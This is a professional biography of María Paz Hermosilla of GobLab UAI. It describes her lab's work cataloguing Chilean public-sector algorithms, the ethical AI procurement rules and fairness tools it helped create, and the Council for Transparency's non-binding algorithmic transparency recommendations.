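# María Paz Hermosilla, director of GobLab at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez: a professional biography

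## Who is María Paz Hermosilla, and how did she come to lead GobLab?

María Paz Hermosilla is a Chilean journalist and public administrator who directs GobLab UAI, the public innovation lab of the School of Government at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, a private non-profit university in Santiago and Viña del Mar. She also teaches data ethics there. Her work focuses on the software that Chilean public bodies use when making decisions about people. Officials began using this software before Chile had binding rules on disclosing it. Hermosilla's team looked for the systems in use and listed those it found in an online catalogue, the Public Algorithms Repository. It also began building tools to make them fairer under a programme called Ethical Algorithms. Hermosilla has also sat on government expert committees on AI and data.

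Public innovation labs have spread across Latin America as technology has changed and citizens have come to expect more of the state. *Innovando para una mejor gestión*, a technical note by Acevedo and Dassen for the Inter-American Development Bank, defines them as units that exist to promote innovation by various means. GobLab UAI is part of a university, so it has no authority over the public bodies it studies and needs their agreement to access their data.

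An automated decision system is software that supports or replaces a decision by a public official, whether or not it uses AI. A fixed formula that ranks applicants for a benefit would count, as would a machine-learning model that does the same. The lab calls such a system a "public algorithm" when a state body runs it. Algorithmic transparency means publishing that the system exists, what it is for, how it works and what data it uses.

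The Council for Transparency oversees Chile's law on access to public information, Law 20.285. *Solicitud de información pública a la Subsecretaría de Obras Públicas*, a page on the state's citizen services portal, ChileAtiende, explains that anyone can use the law to ask a public body for its resolutions, files, contracts, minutes and anything else it has produced with public money, apart from some legal exceptions. But people have to know there is something to ask for, and few know when an algorithm played a part in their case.

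### Journalism and government

Hermosilla earned her journalism degree at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile. She then worked as a journalist for four years, according to *María Hermosilla*, a short contributor's note in Governing, an American magazine on state and local government. She reported, produced and assisted directors in television, and freelanced for National Public Radio, the American public broadcaster. The note, published while she was a student in New York, is the fullest account of this period.

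She then spent five years in the non-profit and public sectors in Santiago. She was chief of staff to the vice minister of energy, then led the citizen relations and information management unit at the Ministry of Public Works for two years. There she carried out open government projects, which aim to open official information and decisions to the public. The note leaves out the names of the projects, the vice minister and the non-profits.

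It also gives no dates for any of these posts, and neither does the career summary that Hermosilla later showed to Congress. She finished her master's degree in 2016 and has spoken of a second year on the course, so she probably arrived in New York in 2014. The five years in Santiago would then have begun around 2009, with the Ministry of Public Works at the end of them. These estimates assume that she had no gap between jobs and studied full-time.

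Her post at Public Works is the most relevant to her later work. The ministry's citizen service offices now take requests under Law 20.285, according to ChileAtiende. It is not clear from Governing whether her unit handled them when she worked there, but her job combined citizen relations with information management, so it must have been closely related. Either way, she had worked on openness within a ministry before she began pressing ministries for it from outside.

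### New York

Hermosilla earned a master's in public administration from New York University's Wagner school in 2016. In her second year she chaired Wagner Tech, a student group. She said in an alumni interview, NYU Wagner's *María Paz Hermosilla*, that the group was "key" to introducing her to fairness, privacy and transparency in the use of AI, which are nearly the same subjects her lab now works on.

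While studying, she was a graduate research assistant at The Governance Lab, a research centre at the university usually known as GovLab. Neither profile describes her work there. With the Inter-American Development Bank, GovLab helped Paraguay's technology ministry design a government innovation lab, comparing existing labs in Europe, North America, Oceania and Latin America and interviewing people who had run them. As a research assistant, she was close to people who thought about how to set up such labs, though nothing shows that she worked on the question herself.

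In the interview with NYU Wagner about how well the school had prepared her, Hermosilla put the management courses first: finance, strategic planning, budgeting and human resources. She needed them all because she was starting an organisation. Courses in data science, design thinking (developing services by trying out prototypes with users) and participatory policymaking gave her methods that the lab went on to use, and the international contacts she made at the university helped her find partners for it. Praise is to be expected when a school interviews its own graduate, but the details are more persuasive, since she would be unlikely to single out budgeting if she hadn't had to do it.

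### The founding of GobLab

GobLab UAI dates from 2017, the year after Hermosilla graduated. "I co-founded and created GobLab from zero," she told NYU Wagner. "Co-founded" implies at least one other founder, but she named none in that interview. *Data Justice Stories* (Leslie, Briggs and colleagues, 2022), a collection of case studies from the Alan Turing Institute in London, gives the year and the school but no founder. There is good evidence that she built up and ran the organisation, but it is unclear how much of the founding was hers alone, whose idea it was, or who at the university first agreed to pay for it.

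The School of Government's aims for the lab in 2017 are also hard to establish, because the statements of purpose all date from later. Hermosilla describes the mission as improving the public sector through data science. Leslie and colleagues describe a lab that does research, training and applied projects with government agencies, civil society organisations and businesses. GobLab was one of twelve partners in the project behind their collection, so this is close to a self-description. By 2025 the lab was an established part of the school. In a profile for the Fulbright programme in Chile, Adolfo Ibáñez University (2025) listed it among the school's academic programmes and networks, next to a doctorate in political processes and a centre for philanthropy, and named "Democracy, Law, and AI" as one of the school's research areas.

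In *Ciencia de Datos de valor Público*, a sociology thesis at the University of Chile, Opazo Marmentini (2022) compared how GobLab and the Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data, a Chilean research centre, organised their AI work to serve democracy. He found a tension at GobLab between its formal democratic aims and others that emerged during its projects. He also found that its dealings with other organisations shaped its goals and internal structure. Under outside pressure, GobLab tended to become more like the organisations around it, which sociologists call isomorphism, while the data institute found informal ways to meet the demands and carry on as before. These findings suggest that partners and funders helped decide what GobLab became, and that its director was not working to a fixed plan from 2017. They are not a criticism of the lab's results.

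GobLab UAI is separate from the Chilean government's own innovation lab, the Laboratorio de Gobierno, which Nesta, the British innovation foundation, also called "GobLab" when it interviewed the lab's staff. The two labs jointly produced *Permitido Innovar* (Carrillo, Paiva and colleagues, 2022), a guide for officials on developing data science projects. Hermosilla was one of nine people who wrote the text.

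Another of the nine was Gabriela Denis, an economist with master's degrees from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. *Gabriela Denis*, her speaker page for the electronic government conference ICEGOV, describes her as an associate researcher at GobLab who had taught a postgraduate data science course on formulating projects. Nieves Valdés, of the university's Business School, is also an associate researcher. Both women appear in documents from 2022, five years after the lab opened, but those documents don't establish whether either was on the founding team. It is not known who worked with Hermosilla in the first months.

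Hermosilla listed the funders of her applied research, but not the amounts, in *Uso responsable de inteligencia artificial en Chile*, the slides for her appearance before a committee of the Chamber of Deputies in October 2023. ANID, Chile's national research agency, had given her two grants from Fondef, its fund for applied research, and one for work on Covid. The foreign and international funders were the Inter-American Development Bank, the development bank CAF, the Alan Turing Institute and the Lacuna Fund, which pays for machine-learning datasets that others can use. BID Lab, the Inter-American Development Bank's innovation arm, paid for the first phase of the Ethical Algorithms project. ANID funded the second, which began in July 2023, according to Indice Latam.

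### The child malnutrition data

The Lacuna grant funded a project by GobLab and its partners to build a database on child malnutrition, which in Chile mostly means excess weight. JUNAEB (2025), the state agency for school aid and scholarships, found in its 2024 survey that 50.9% of the pupils it assessed were overweight or obese, while 5.7% were undernourished or at risk of it. The rates for excess weight are lower among younger children. In *A Project to Address Childhood Malnutrition Through the Use of Data*, Hermosilla and Valdés (2024) cite Ministry of Health figures showing that 22.44% of under-sixes whom the public health system monitors were overweight and 14.06% were obese.

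Researchers studying why some children gain too much weight, or what it costs to treat them, need to combine data on each child's body measurements, family income, schooling and medical care. In Chile, different agencies hold these records, so the project's solution was an integrated database that follows children over several years. Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez ran the project through its schools of Government, Business and Psychology, with GobLab representing the School of Government. The Ministry of Health was to take charge of the finished database.

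For example, the Superintendencia de Salud (2022), which supervises Chile's health insurers, agreed to give the university eight sets of records from 2007 onwards, including hospital discharges, subsidised treatments, medical leave and insurance contracts. It replaced names, home addresses and national identity numbers with an anonymised code for each person, so that the university could link each person's records across files without learning who they were. Everyone with access had to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the university could use the data only for this project. It also promised to give the database design to the ministry under an open-source licence.

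The university first wrote to the regulator on 8 July 2021. The Lacuna Fund awarded the grant that December, the two sides signed in July 2022, and the regulator gave its formal approval that November, about sixteen months after the first letter. Chilean law forbids holders of health data from passing on sensitive records without the patient's consent, except to provide health benefits or to fulfil their own legal purposes, so the Superintendencia de Salud had to explain why its legal functions covered the transfer. It also had to assign five staff to the project for a combined 41 hours a month, by its own estimate. The regulator was one of several public partners, along with JUNAEB, the public health insurer Fonasa, the ministry and the National Commission for Evaluation and Productivity.

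Hermosilla and Valdés drew the same lesson when they wrote about the project for the Inter-American Development Bank in September 2024. They reported that the main difficulties were legal and administrative, since the technology was affordable and fairly easy to adapt. The agencies made progress because they shared the concrete aim of reducing malnutrition among children. Hermosilla and Valdés also acknowledged that a database with names would have let researchers do more, but the team chose anonymity. The team also assessed the privacy risks and adapted the "Five Safes", a framework for deciding who may use sensitive data, for what purpose and under what conditions.

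By then the repository covered 2012 to 2022, a shorter period than the regulator's files allowed, and the partners were working to update it every year. Hermosilla and Valdés call it the first of its kind in the country. They had left much of the improvement in data quality to the next phase, and they wrote that the causes of malnutrition, its costs to the health service and the effects of particular programmes were still to be learned. The project had produced a research tool but no findings yet about children's weight. Many people share the credit for it. Hermosilla led the lab and co-wrote the public account, but the university named Valdés as coordinator in its agreement with the regulator.

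## What did her team find out about the algorithms the Chilean state uses?

In 2019, two years before the university asked the health regulator for its records, Hermosilla's lab filed information requests with public bodies about seven of their automated systems. It received only one complete answer, according to her slides, *Transparencia algorítmica y derecho de acceso a la información*. She doesn't name the systems or explain how the other six answers fell short, so some may have been partial and others refusals.

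Seven requests are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the experience led the lab to rely on what public bodies had already published when it began its catalogue of algorithms. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024), a report for the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI, explains that such requests cost a lot and often went unanswered.

### The 2021 survey

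The Council for Transparency, which could ask with more authority, sent an official letter to the 870 public bodies it supervises. The letter came with a spreadsheet for recording each automated decision system's name, its purpose, the unit responsible, any personal data it used and any information already open to the public. Answering was voluntary. The letter allowed ten days, but the Council accepted replies from 15 January to 31 March 2021. Garrido, Lapostol and Hermosilla (2021) published the results that October in *Transparencia algorítmica en el sector público*.

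A third of the bodies, 285, sent a valid answer. Of these, 54 reported at least one system and 231 said they had none. The researchers checked every "no" with a standard web search and found that some bodies had publicised systems they now denied having. The team sent the evidence to 14 of these bodies, and none replied. Counting those 14 would raise the share of respondents with a system from 19% to about 24%. Bodies that do intelligence work said they used such systems but couldn't identify them.

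Some of the denials may have been honest mistakes. *Informe nacional de Chile*, a legal study by Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina, two professors of administrative law, attributes them to a lack of knowledge. Many bodies were unsure what to report, and several wrote back to ask whether planning software, open data portals or online payments counted.

Public bodies had reported 219 systems, but the researchers rejected 59.4% of them because they weren't automated decision systems. The rejected systems included software that only stored or transmitted data, public dashboards, and tools for payments or managing staff. The researchers kept systems that pointed an official towards a course of action, for example by classifying a case, ranking requests or recommending approval. If a description was too vague to judge, they looked for manuals and technical documents, and dropped the system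 only if they found no public information. Dropping some of the most obscure systems probably makes the state look a little more open than it was.

That left 92 systems of very different kinds. Sercotec, the state agency for small businesses, used one in a funding competition. It disqualified firms that exceeded an annual sales limit or hadn't declared their VAT, scored the others on how far their sales had fallen, and ranked them to help officials choose a cut-off. The municipality of Pinto reported a machine that took visitors' temperatures and dispensed hand gel. A biometric time clock for municipal staff in Renca also stayed on the list, which seems to conflict with the rule against staff management tools. Health accounted for 37% of the systems, economic affairs for 13%, and public order and security for 12%.

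Most of the systems used personal data, and most served a core function of the institution rather than its internal administration. Garrido and colleagues report 77.4% for the first and 76.3% for the second. These percentages correspond to 72 and 71 systems out of 93, though their text gives a total of 92. Figures of 78.3% and 76.1% also circulate, and these fit 72 and 70 systems out of 92. The difference is trivial, but with so few systems, each one accounts for about a percentage point.

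About 80% of the systems had no information on the institution's own website. The study counted 18 systems where the institution's website disclosed both that the system existed and what it was for. Press reports, suppliers' pages and entries on the state procurement portal didn't count. Arriagada and Garrido give a lower number of systems with any public information, 11 out of 90, and don't explain the difference, although Romina Garrido worked on both studies.

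The 92 entries also include repeats. Four systems account for 20 of them because several municipalities and health services reported the same one. One of the four, a clinical records package called Rayen, appears eight times. Merging the repeats leaves about 77 different systems. Two-thirds of the bodies gave no valid answer, and those that did chose to respond, so nobody can say how well these systems represent the rest. It is fair to conclude that most of the reported systems used personal data and were not explained on official websites, but not that 78% of the Chilean state's algorithms use personal data.

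### A closer look at twelve systems

For the second part of the study, the researchers chose 12 of the systems and looked for everything the public could learn about them. The 12 systems included the national school admission algorithm, a neural network that Fonasa used to analyse medical leave, a tool that screens diabetics for eye disease, and a University of Aysén system that flags first-year students at risk of dropping out. The researchers' 13 criteria, taken from questions written by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, covered each system's legal basis, data sources, logic and cost, who built it, which groups it affected, and what the institution using it did to reduce the risks.

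The researchers found information on between 4 and 12 of the 13 criteria, depending on the system, and on at least 10 for half of the systems. They had chosen only from systems with some published information, and they gave credit for anything they could find, including suppliers' websites and the bodies' replies to the Council's letter. Both choices help explain why these results look much better than the survey's. The material was scattered across documents written for other purposes. Garrido and colleagues describe assembling it as considerable work, and few people affected by a decision would have time to do it.

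The researchers found general explanations of how systems worked that did not give away suppliers' intellectual property. Protecting that property is a common argument for secrecy. The researchers then drafted a disclosure standard, which contributed to the recommendations the Council issued in 2024.

The same three researchers presented work on the subject in June 2023 at FAccT, an academic conference in Chicago on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. *Algorithmic Transparency from the South* (Lapostol Piderit, Garrido Iglesias and Hermosilla Cornejo, 2023) examined how transparent the algorithms of Chile's public administration were. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of research on making AI understandable, summarises a Chilean project, probably this one, in which researchers systematically assessed the government's automated decision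 systems against a transparency framework and stressed that the public needed to be able to find and understand them. The team had used the same method on the 12 systems, so the paper is probably a peer-reviewed version of the earlier findings and shouldn't count as separate confirmation of them.

### The Public Algorithms Repository

The lab's catalogue began in 2020, when an engineering student wanted to write a thesis on data science and the common good, and Hermosilla took it on. Academics at the lab already had a model in mind, a collection of open data case studies from New York University, where Hermosilla had studied. The catalogue, called the Public Algorithms Repository, opened in 2021 with 25 systems. According to Arriagada and Garrido, the team first wanted to show officials what data science could do for public services, and only later saw that the catalogue could also make the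 state more transparent.

To qualify, a system has to at least partly automate a decision, be in use at a Chilean public institution, and have at least one source of information from the institution itself. Research assistants search press releases, social media, official websites and public tenders, and write up what they find. An editorial committee meets every month to accept systems, reject them or keep them under observation. It keeps a system under observation if an institution has announced it but not yet introduced it. The committee's members are unpaid and include GobLab staff, outside researchers, and people from the Council for Transparency and the government's digital secretariat. They have no set protocol, and add a system when everyone agrees.

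Each entry on the website has 17 fields, including the institution and unit responsible, the system's purpose, launch date, status and funding, whether it uses personal data, and whether it counts as AI. The downloadable version adds the amount spent and the currency. No field records the code or whether a person supervises the system, and the team often can't tell which technique the software uses. Readers can therefore learn that a system exists and roughly what it does, but not whether it treats people fairly.

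Arriagada and Garrido both work at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, so their account is not independent, but they are frank about the catalogue's faults. A team member told them that nobody on the team was an expert in research methods and that they had structured the catalogue in their own way. Assistants usually leave after three to six months, and each has stored and classified data differently. The team has had to correct entries that labelled ordinary algorithms as AI. The lab pays for most of the work with income from training and consulting.

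Even so, researchers choose case studies from the catalogue, and journalists have used it to investigate automated decisions. A woman from the hospital in Melipilla contacted the team about a system she had seen in the catalogue, and ended up meeting the university group that had helped another hospital build it. The catalogue has also served as a model for similar catalogues in Mexico and Colombia.

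### How complete is the catalogue?

The repository grew from 50 systems in 2021 to 101 in late 2024, and then to 117. *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, the handover report of the science ministry (MinCiencia), dates the 117 to December 2024 in its text but to 2025 in a chart, probably because GobLab counted the systems in 2024 and published the total in its 2025 report. *Transparencia algorítmica y sistema de decisiones automatizadas en salud* (Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana, 2025) gives 127 as the total in that GobLab report. This is probably an error, because the report's funding percentages match whole numbers of systems out of 117 but not out of 127.

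The state's use of these systems has probably grown, and Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina attribute the catalogue's rise from 50 to 117 systems to that growth. But the catalogue also gets longer whenever the team finds a system that was already running. The 2021 survey found about 77 different systems when the catalogue listed 50. Measured from 77, the increase to 117 is about 50%, although the survey and the catalogue had different rules for which systems to include.

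The bigger gap arises because the lab needs an official source for each system. It can't include a system that an institution never mentions, and the survey suggests that institutions often say nothing. In Consejo para la Transparencia's *Evaluación de Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026), six of the nine bodies that admitted to having such systems still hadn't activated the web section that the Council recommends for describing them. Chile had no state register that could fill the gap, so 117 is best treated as a minimum, covering only the systems the lab could document.

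The entries are also incomplete. Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina report that 36.8% of the 117 systems had no funding information, and that the amount was known in only 28.7% of cases. A system may also exist without mattering much. Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana used information requests to investigate an algorithm in the health system and found a pilot of limited usefulness.

### Registers in other countries

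Official registers have similar gaps. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records from 17 registers and catalogues, including Chile's. The United States had 3,611 records, the Netherlands 1,507, Norway 179 and the United Kingdom 133. They warn against treating any register as a census, because each has its own rules about what to include. They could match only nine systems between the Dutch register and the 168 Dutch entries in a European Union catalogue. Few registers include the information that matters most to someone with a complaint. Only the American one has a field for appeals, and only the American and Dutch ones have a field for risks.

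Counts of public-sector AI systems in Latin America vary widely depending on who does the counting. The United Nations' economic commission for the region found 272 in 20 countries at the end of 2024, with Colombia first at 64 and Chile second at 45. A few months later, *Report of AI Repositories v. 2.0* (Gutiérrez, Castellanos-Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) listed 772 in 25 countries and territories. It included 259 in Colombia, the researchers' own country, and Chile was no longer in the top three. Their separate catalogue of automated decision systems in Colombia, which like GobLab's includes software without AI, has 400 entries. Given how much counts vary, this is not good evidence that the Colombian state automates three times as much as the Chilean one. The Colombian team also had trouble tracing spending, and found the amount invested for only 28% of the systems.

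Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, found that fewer than one in five of the 135 countries they assessed require public bodies to disclose their algorithms. Three of the 36 countries in an OECD survey cited by Das and Guha had a mandatory register of AI uses, and ten more had a voluntary one. The United Kingdom had only nine records in late 2024, when its disclosure mandate was still new, but Das and Guha counted 133 in 2026.

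## What did the Ethical Algorithms project build, and have public bodies used it?

The catalogue covers systems that public bodies already use, whereas the Ethical Algorithms project, which Hermosilla directs, tries to intervene while officials are still buying or building them. In late 2019 the Inter-American Development Bank launched fAIr LAC, an initiative for ethical AI in Latin America and the Caribbean. Hermosilla coordinated talks with BID Lab to secure funding for a Chilean project, according to *Ethical Algorithms*, an Indice Latam article that quotes her and several of the partners. The university and BID Lab signed an agreement in December 2020. The article doesn't give the size of the grant.

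The project began with public procurement because the state's tender rules for decision systems contained no ethical requirements. The bank's project page, fAIr LAC's *Chile Compra*, notes that more than 80 sets of ethical guidelines for AI had appeared worldwide in five years, but few public-sector projects had followed such principles. Private companies build most of these systems, so the state can influence them through what it requires when it buys them. The bank also wanted to create openings for start-ups and small firms that could meet the new standards.

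ChileCompra, the state procurement agency, joined in 2020 and took on the rules for buyers. The government's digital division worked with the university on an August 2022 guide to planning data science projects ethically. The Council for Transparency joined in 2022 to work on a disclosure rule. The science ministry helped develop fAIr Venture, an experimental method for assessing the ethical risks and social impact of investments in AI. Magical, a start-up accelerator, was also a partner, but Indice Latam doesn't describe its role. The social security institute let the lab test its methods on a real model, and the Civil Service joined in August 2023.

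### The procurement rules

ChileCompra approved standard tender terms for data science and AI projects in 2022 and published them in January 2023, after the Comptroller General had cleared them. Public bodies can use these terms as a ready-made legal text when they invite bids. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* credits the terms jointly to ChileCompra and the university, and lists user profiling, fraud detection and predictive models among the services they cover.

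Consejo para la Transparencia's *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026), a review by the Council's inspection unit, summarises the terms' requirements for suppliers, which cover intellectual property, security, access to systems, and the return or deletion of data when the work ends. If a supplier will handle personal data, it must sign a written contract that states the purpose, the type of data and the duration. The supplier can't use the data for anything else or pass it on without express permission, and its duty of confidentiality never expires.

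The terms also let the buyer request an independent audit of the algorithm. The audit can cover its design, development and implementation if any of these could disadvantage groups protected by Chile's anti-discrimination and privacy laws. Under these terms, only the buyer can request the audit, and it can do so before anyone has complained.

ChileCompra followed up in 2023 with Directive 44, which advises officials on the whole purchase, from defining the problem to managing the contract. It recommends weighing the risks to people whose data the system will process. It also recommends a clause obliging the supplier to explain, in terms the buyer can understand, how the system reaches its results. Otherwise officials may be unable to explain a decision to the person it affects. The directive also suggests contract clauses for audits, which it treats as checks on a finished model to find bias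 and poor performance and establish who is responsible for them.

Hermosilla told the Chamber of Deputies in October 2023 that twenty companies had taken part in the project's pilot tenders. It is less clear how much public bodies have used ChileCompra's terms since then. In February 2024, the Superintendencia de Seguridad Social, which supervises the social security system, ordered a model for handling complaints about medical leave, at a cost of 55.2 million pesos. Its tender had almost the same title as the terms, so the agency probably used them.

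Many contracts never go to tender, though. The Council's review lists five contracts with outside suppliers, three of which were direct awards. Two of those three date from 2025, one for the Electoral Service's system for assigning polling places and the other for work on the school admission algorithm. The standard terms were already available then, but they were written for tenders and would not normally apply to either contract.

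The World Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit research group, reported that tenders require Rodrigo Moya, who heads the superintendency's digital transformation unit, to balance legal and ethical criteria against cost and competition.

### From a binding rule to recommendations

The disclosure rule took longer to develop and changed more. It was based on the standard that Garrido and colleagues drafted for their 2021 study. The university and the Council produced a preliminary version in March and April 2022, held working groups in May and June, and wrote a draft in July and August. They tested it from August to October on seven algorithms in four public bodies.

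In the pilot, the bodies published information in three parts. The first identified each system and its version, owner and supplier. The second named the services that used it and the rules behind them. The third explained its purpose and logic, the personal data it used, any profiles it created and whether people could complain. Civil society groups that might need such information also took part in the working groups and pilot. The team then adjusted the draft based on how hard officials found it to gather the information and how useful readers found the result.

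Hermosilla (2023), in *El ABC de la Inteligencia Artificial en la Administración Pública*, places the final draft between November 2022 and April 2023 and the public consultation in October and November 2023. Up to this point the plan was a "general instruction" that public bodies would have to obey. In OECD OPSI's blog post *Chile's road to algorithmic transparency*, the partners promised that the instruction would require more than a thousand agencies to report their algorithms. On 16 October 2023 Hermosilla told deputies that the Council was preparing binding regulation.

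On 1 August 2024, the Council's board instead voted unanimously for recommendations. The Council issued them as Resolution 372 on 12 August, and the official gazette published them on 30 August. According to the Council's guide for public bodies, Consejo para la Transparencia (2025), its general instructions are compulsory, while recommendations are good practices that bodies can choose to adopt.

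The resolution (Consejo para la Transparencia, 2024) gives no reason for the change. It mentions bills on AI and personal data that were then before Congress, so the Council may have preferred to wait for legislation, but it doesn't say so. The later guide defends gradual adoption without explaining why the Council dropped the binding version.

Hermosilla's view of the change is not known. Romina Garrido, then the lab's deputy director, welcomed the recommendations "with great enthusiasm" in a Council press release that Mediabanco (2024) republished. She called them the result of two years of joint work and a significant advance in regulating public-sector algorithms. She didn't mention in the release that the rule had been meant to be binding.

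Indice Latam quotes Hermosilla as saying that the final regulation came out in 2023 and was the first of its kind in Latin America. The date is wrong, since her own slides show the consultation only starting that October. The claim to be first is also doubtful, because the Council's 2026 review describes a 2022 Colombian decree that imposed four algorithmic transparency obligations on public bodies.

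Under Resolution 372, public bodies should publish information about systems that affect people's fundamental rights or their access to benefits and services, and update it every month. The resolution keeps the pilot's three parts. Among other things, a body should explain what leads to a negative decision, such as a refused subsidy, describe the data used to train the system, and link to any impact assessments. Systems still in testing are exempt.

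Law 20.285 already required some of the practices the resolution describes, such as answering information requests and publishing contracts. According to the resolution, technical complexity is not a legal ground for secrecy, and a body that can't explain a "black box" system should say why and provide whatever other information it can.

### Three free tools

In the project's second phase, with ANID funding, the team turned to software that officials could use themselves and built three tools, all free, open-source and in Spanish. Hermosilla calls them "last-mile" tools, meaning they should make ethical standards simple to apply.

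The first is an algorithmic impact assessment, which helps a team identify risks before they cause harm. The second measures bias and statistical fairness by comparing a model's results between groups. The third is a transparency sheet for any kind of data science or AI model, with 44 questions in nine sections. Officials enter information about a system and its context, and the tool produces a PDF that they can keep as an internal record or publish.

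The transparency sheet and the fairness tool came out first, probably in 2024. Hermosilla led their presentation to about a hundred public-sector innovators and invited their institutions to join new pilots. According to Ministerio de Hacienda's *Ministerios de Ciencia y Hacienda lanzan herramientas para un desarrollo responsable*, three public bodies described their experience at the event. The Civil Service had worked with the sheet in competitions for senior public posts. The social security institute had measured bias in a predictive model, and the superintendency planned to do the same for complaints about medical leave and insurance. These cases show that officials have tried the methods, but they don't show how many use them routinely.

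### A worked example of fairness

The social security institute, the Instituto de Previsión Social, pays pensions and other state benefits. It has a neural network that predicts which people will never collect one of these benefits, the Universal Guaranteed Pension. The figures below are invented to show how a fairness check on such a model could work.

| Invented figures | Women | Men |
|---|---:|---:|
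| People due the benefit | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who will not collect it | 100 | 100 |
| Non-collectors the model flags | 80 | 60 |
| Non-collectors the model misses | 20 | 40 |
| Collectors the model flags by mistake | 30 | 30 |

The model is right about 950 of the 1,000 women (80 correctly flagged and 870 correctly left alone) and 930 of the 1,000 men, so its overall accuracy looks similar, at 95% and 93%. But it finds 80% of the 100 women who won't collect and only 60% of the 100 men who won't. Overall accuracy barely reflects this gap of 20 percentage points because most people do collect.

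The model makes the opposite mistake equally often for women and men, wrongly flagging 30 of the 900 in each group who would have collected (3.3%).

Whether this model is fair depends on what the institute does with the predictions. If staff phone the people it flags to remind them about their money, men lose out, because 40 men get no call, compared with 20 women. If the institute holds back payments to the people it flags, false alarms matter more, and men and women fare the same on that measure. A team therefore has to decide which mistake does more harm before choosing a fairness measure.

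### The institute's real pilot

The institute's project aimed to reduce the number of payments that went uncollected. GobLab advised on the models, carried out an algorithmic impact assessment, measured statistical fairness and tried out UNESCO's tool for assessing ethical impact. José Francisco Silva, who ran the project at the institute, said at the launch event that his team had worked with the university several times to check whether the model was biased.

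Neither Hermosilla nor the Ministerio de Hacienda reported the answer. Their accounts give no error rates for different groups and don't mention any resulting change to the model. The pilot is good evidence that the lab and a large public agency carried out the checks together, but not yet that the checks made the model fairer.

For the Council's 2026 review, the institute said that a report on the model's results, progress or auditing existed. The institute also publishes information about the model and an explanatory video. It told the Council that no third party had helped design or run the model, although it has a collaboration agreement with GobLab for that system.

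In its entry, the institute also states that the model doesn't sort people into profiles. This seems to conflict with Resolution 372's definition of profiling, which includes automated predictions about a person's behaviour. The Council recorded the answer without challenging it, so an entry can follow the format and still mislead readers about what a system does.

### What the Council found in 2025

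The Council carried out its checks in September 2025 and published the results in May 2026. It chose 18 central government bodies that seemed likely to use automated systems in providing benefits or services. It identified them from official websites, GobLab's own repository and replies to a letter it had sent to 1,254 institutions in March 2025. On 16 September, posing as a member of the public, it sent each body an information request for manuals, contracts, audit reports and rules on personal data.

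Ten bodies reported 14 systems in total, though one said its system was no longer in use. Of the nine with current systems, six had no algorithmic transparency section on their websites. The other eight bodies in the sample reported no current system, and one of them, the agricultural development institute, said it didn't know whether it had any.

The Council separately checked the ten bodies that had activated the section, nine in central government and one regional government. Only three published information about systems: the social security institute, the Undersecretariat for Social Evaluation and the insolvency regulator. The other seven said they had no systems or no information to report, so they don't count as ignoring the recommendations.

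Six of the 18 requests received answers that broke the rules on access to information, five because they were incomplete and one because it was late. Two bodies, the public health insurer Fonasa and the social security superintendency, also refused part of what the Council asked for, arguing that disclosure would interfere with their inspections. The Council received manuals or decision criteria for only six of the 14 systems.

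The social security institute and the superintendency were among the bodies that gave incomplete answers, even though both took part in the project as GobLab partners. The science ministry was also a partner, but its undersecretariat had no documents about its "Open Data Robot". It explained that a previous minister's office, which left in March 2022, had developed the system.

### Would a binding rule work better?

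These results are disappointing for voluntary rules, but the sample is small, and the Council chose the bodies because they seemed likely to have systems. The recommendations were also just 13 months old, and the Council had presented its guide only that July, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Consejo para la Transparencia lanza guía para fortalecer la transparencia* (2025).

Making the recommendations binding would probably not be enough if officials can't find the documents or don't know which of their systems count. In the same review, four of the nine bodies with current systems met their existing legal duty to answer information requests fully and on time, while three followed the voluntary recommendations. All five incomplete answers came from those nine bodies. The comparison is rough because the two tasks are different.

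The best argument for the Council's approach is that its guide lets bodies move at a pace that suits their technical experience, starting with a few systems and adding others later. The 2021 survey had shown that officials were unsure what to report, so a compulsory register might have filled up with bad entries. *Algoritmos en el Estado qué y cuánto sabemos* (2025), an opinion article from Radio Nuevo Mundo, adds that flexible tools can keep up with changing technology, and that regulation should let AI reach its potential while protecting people's freedoms.

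Aisén Etcheverry, the science minister at the time of the launch, expected the bills on AI and personal data to turn voluntary ethical demands into legal ones, so she urged public bodies to start using the lab's tools.

The case for a binding rule is stronger if bodies only have to declare whether they have a system. This takes much less work than explaining a neural network, and others can check a body's published statement that it has none. When a body has no transparency section, people can't tell whether it uses no algorithms, hasn't looked, or would prefer not to say. Making the declaration compulsory and phasing in the fuller explanation would deal with that problem while giving officials time to learn.

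## What has she advised the government and Congress to do, and what is she working on now?

On 16 October 2023, Hermosilla told a Chamber of Deputies committee that Congress should prioritize reforming the data protection law. She also said statistical fairness checks should be compulsory whenever a system affects people. By then she was already advising the government.

### Advisory roles

According to her slides, Hermosilla sat on the science ministry's expert committee for the National AI Policy and on a ministry advisory committee on public-interest data. That term usually means data that could benefit the public if researchers or officials had access to it, regardless of who holds it.

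The government published its first AI policy in October 2021 and updated it in 2024. Her list dates from between the two, so she may have advised on the first version, the update or both. The ministry decided what went into each version, so neither is a reliable guide to her own views.

She also directed the coordinating committee of a consortium of universities seeking an integrated data infrastructure. Her lab had seen the need for one while building the child malnutrition database. A permanent system for linking official records could spare later projects from negotiating with each agency separately.

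Her fourth role was associate collaborator at CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, which sounds like a looser affiliation than a staff post. It is unclear which of the four roles she still holds.

The slides also cover several years of support for people who use data science in public policy in Chile and Latin America, beginning with a 2019 course for senior public managers. This support includes two Inter-American Development Bank publications, *La gestión ética de los datos*, on data ethics, and *Uso responsable de IA para política pública*, a manual for planning projects. Hermosilla did not separate her own contribution to this shared work from other people's.

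### Why data protection came first

The reform she wanted deputies to prioritise would require organisations to disclose that they make automated decisions. People could ask for an explanation of a decision and meaningful information about its logic. They could also object to automated decisions, including those based on profiling, that had legal effects on them or affected them significantly. In several situations, organisations would have to assess the risks to personal data.

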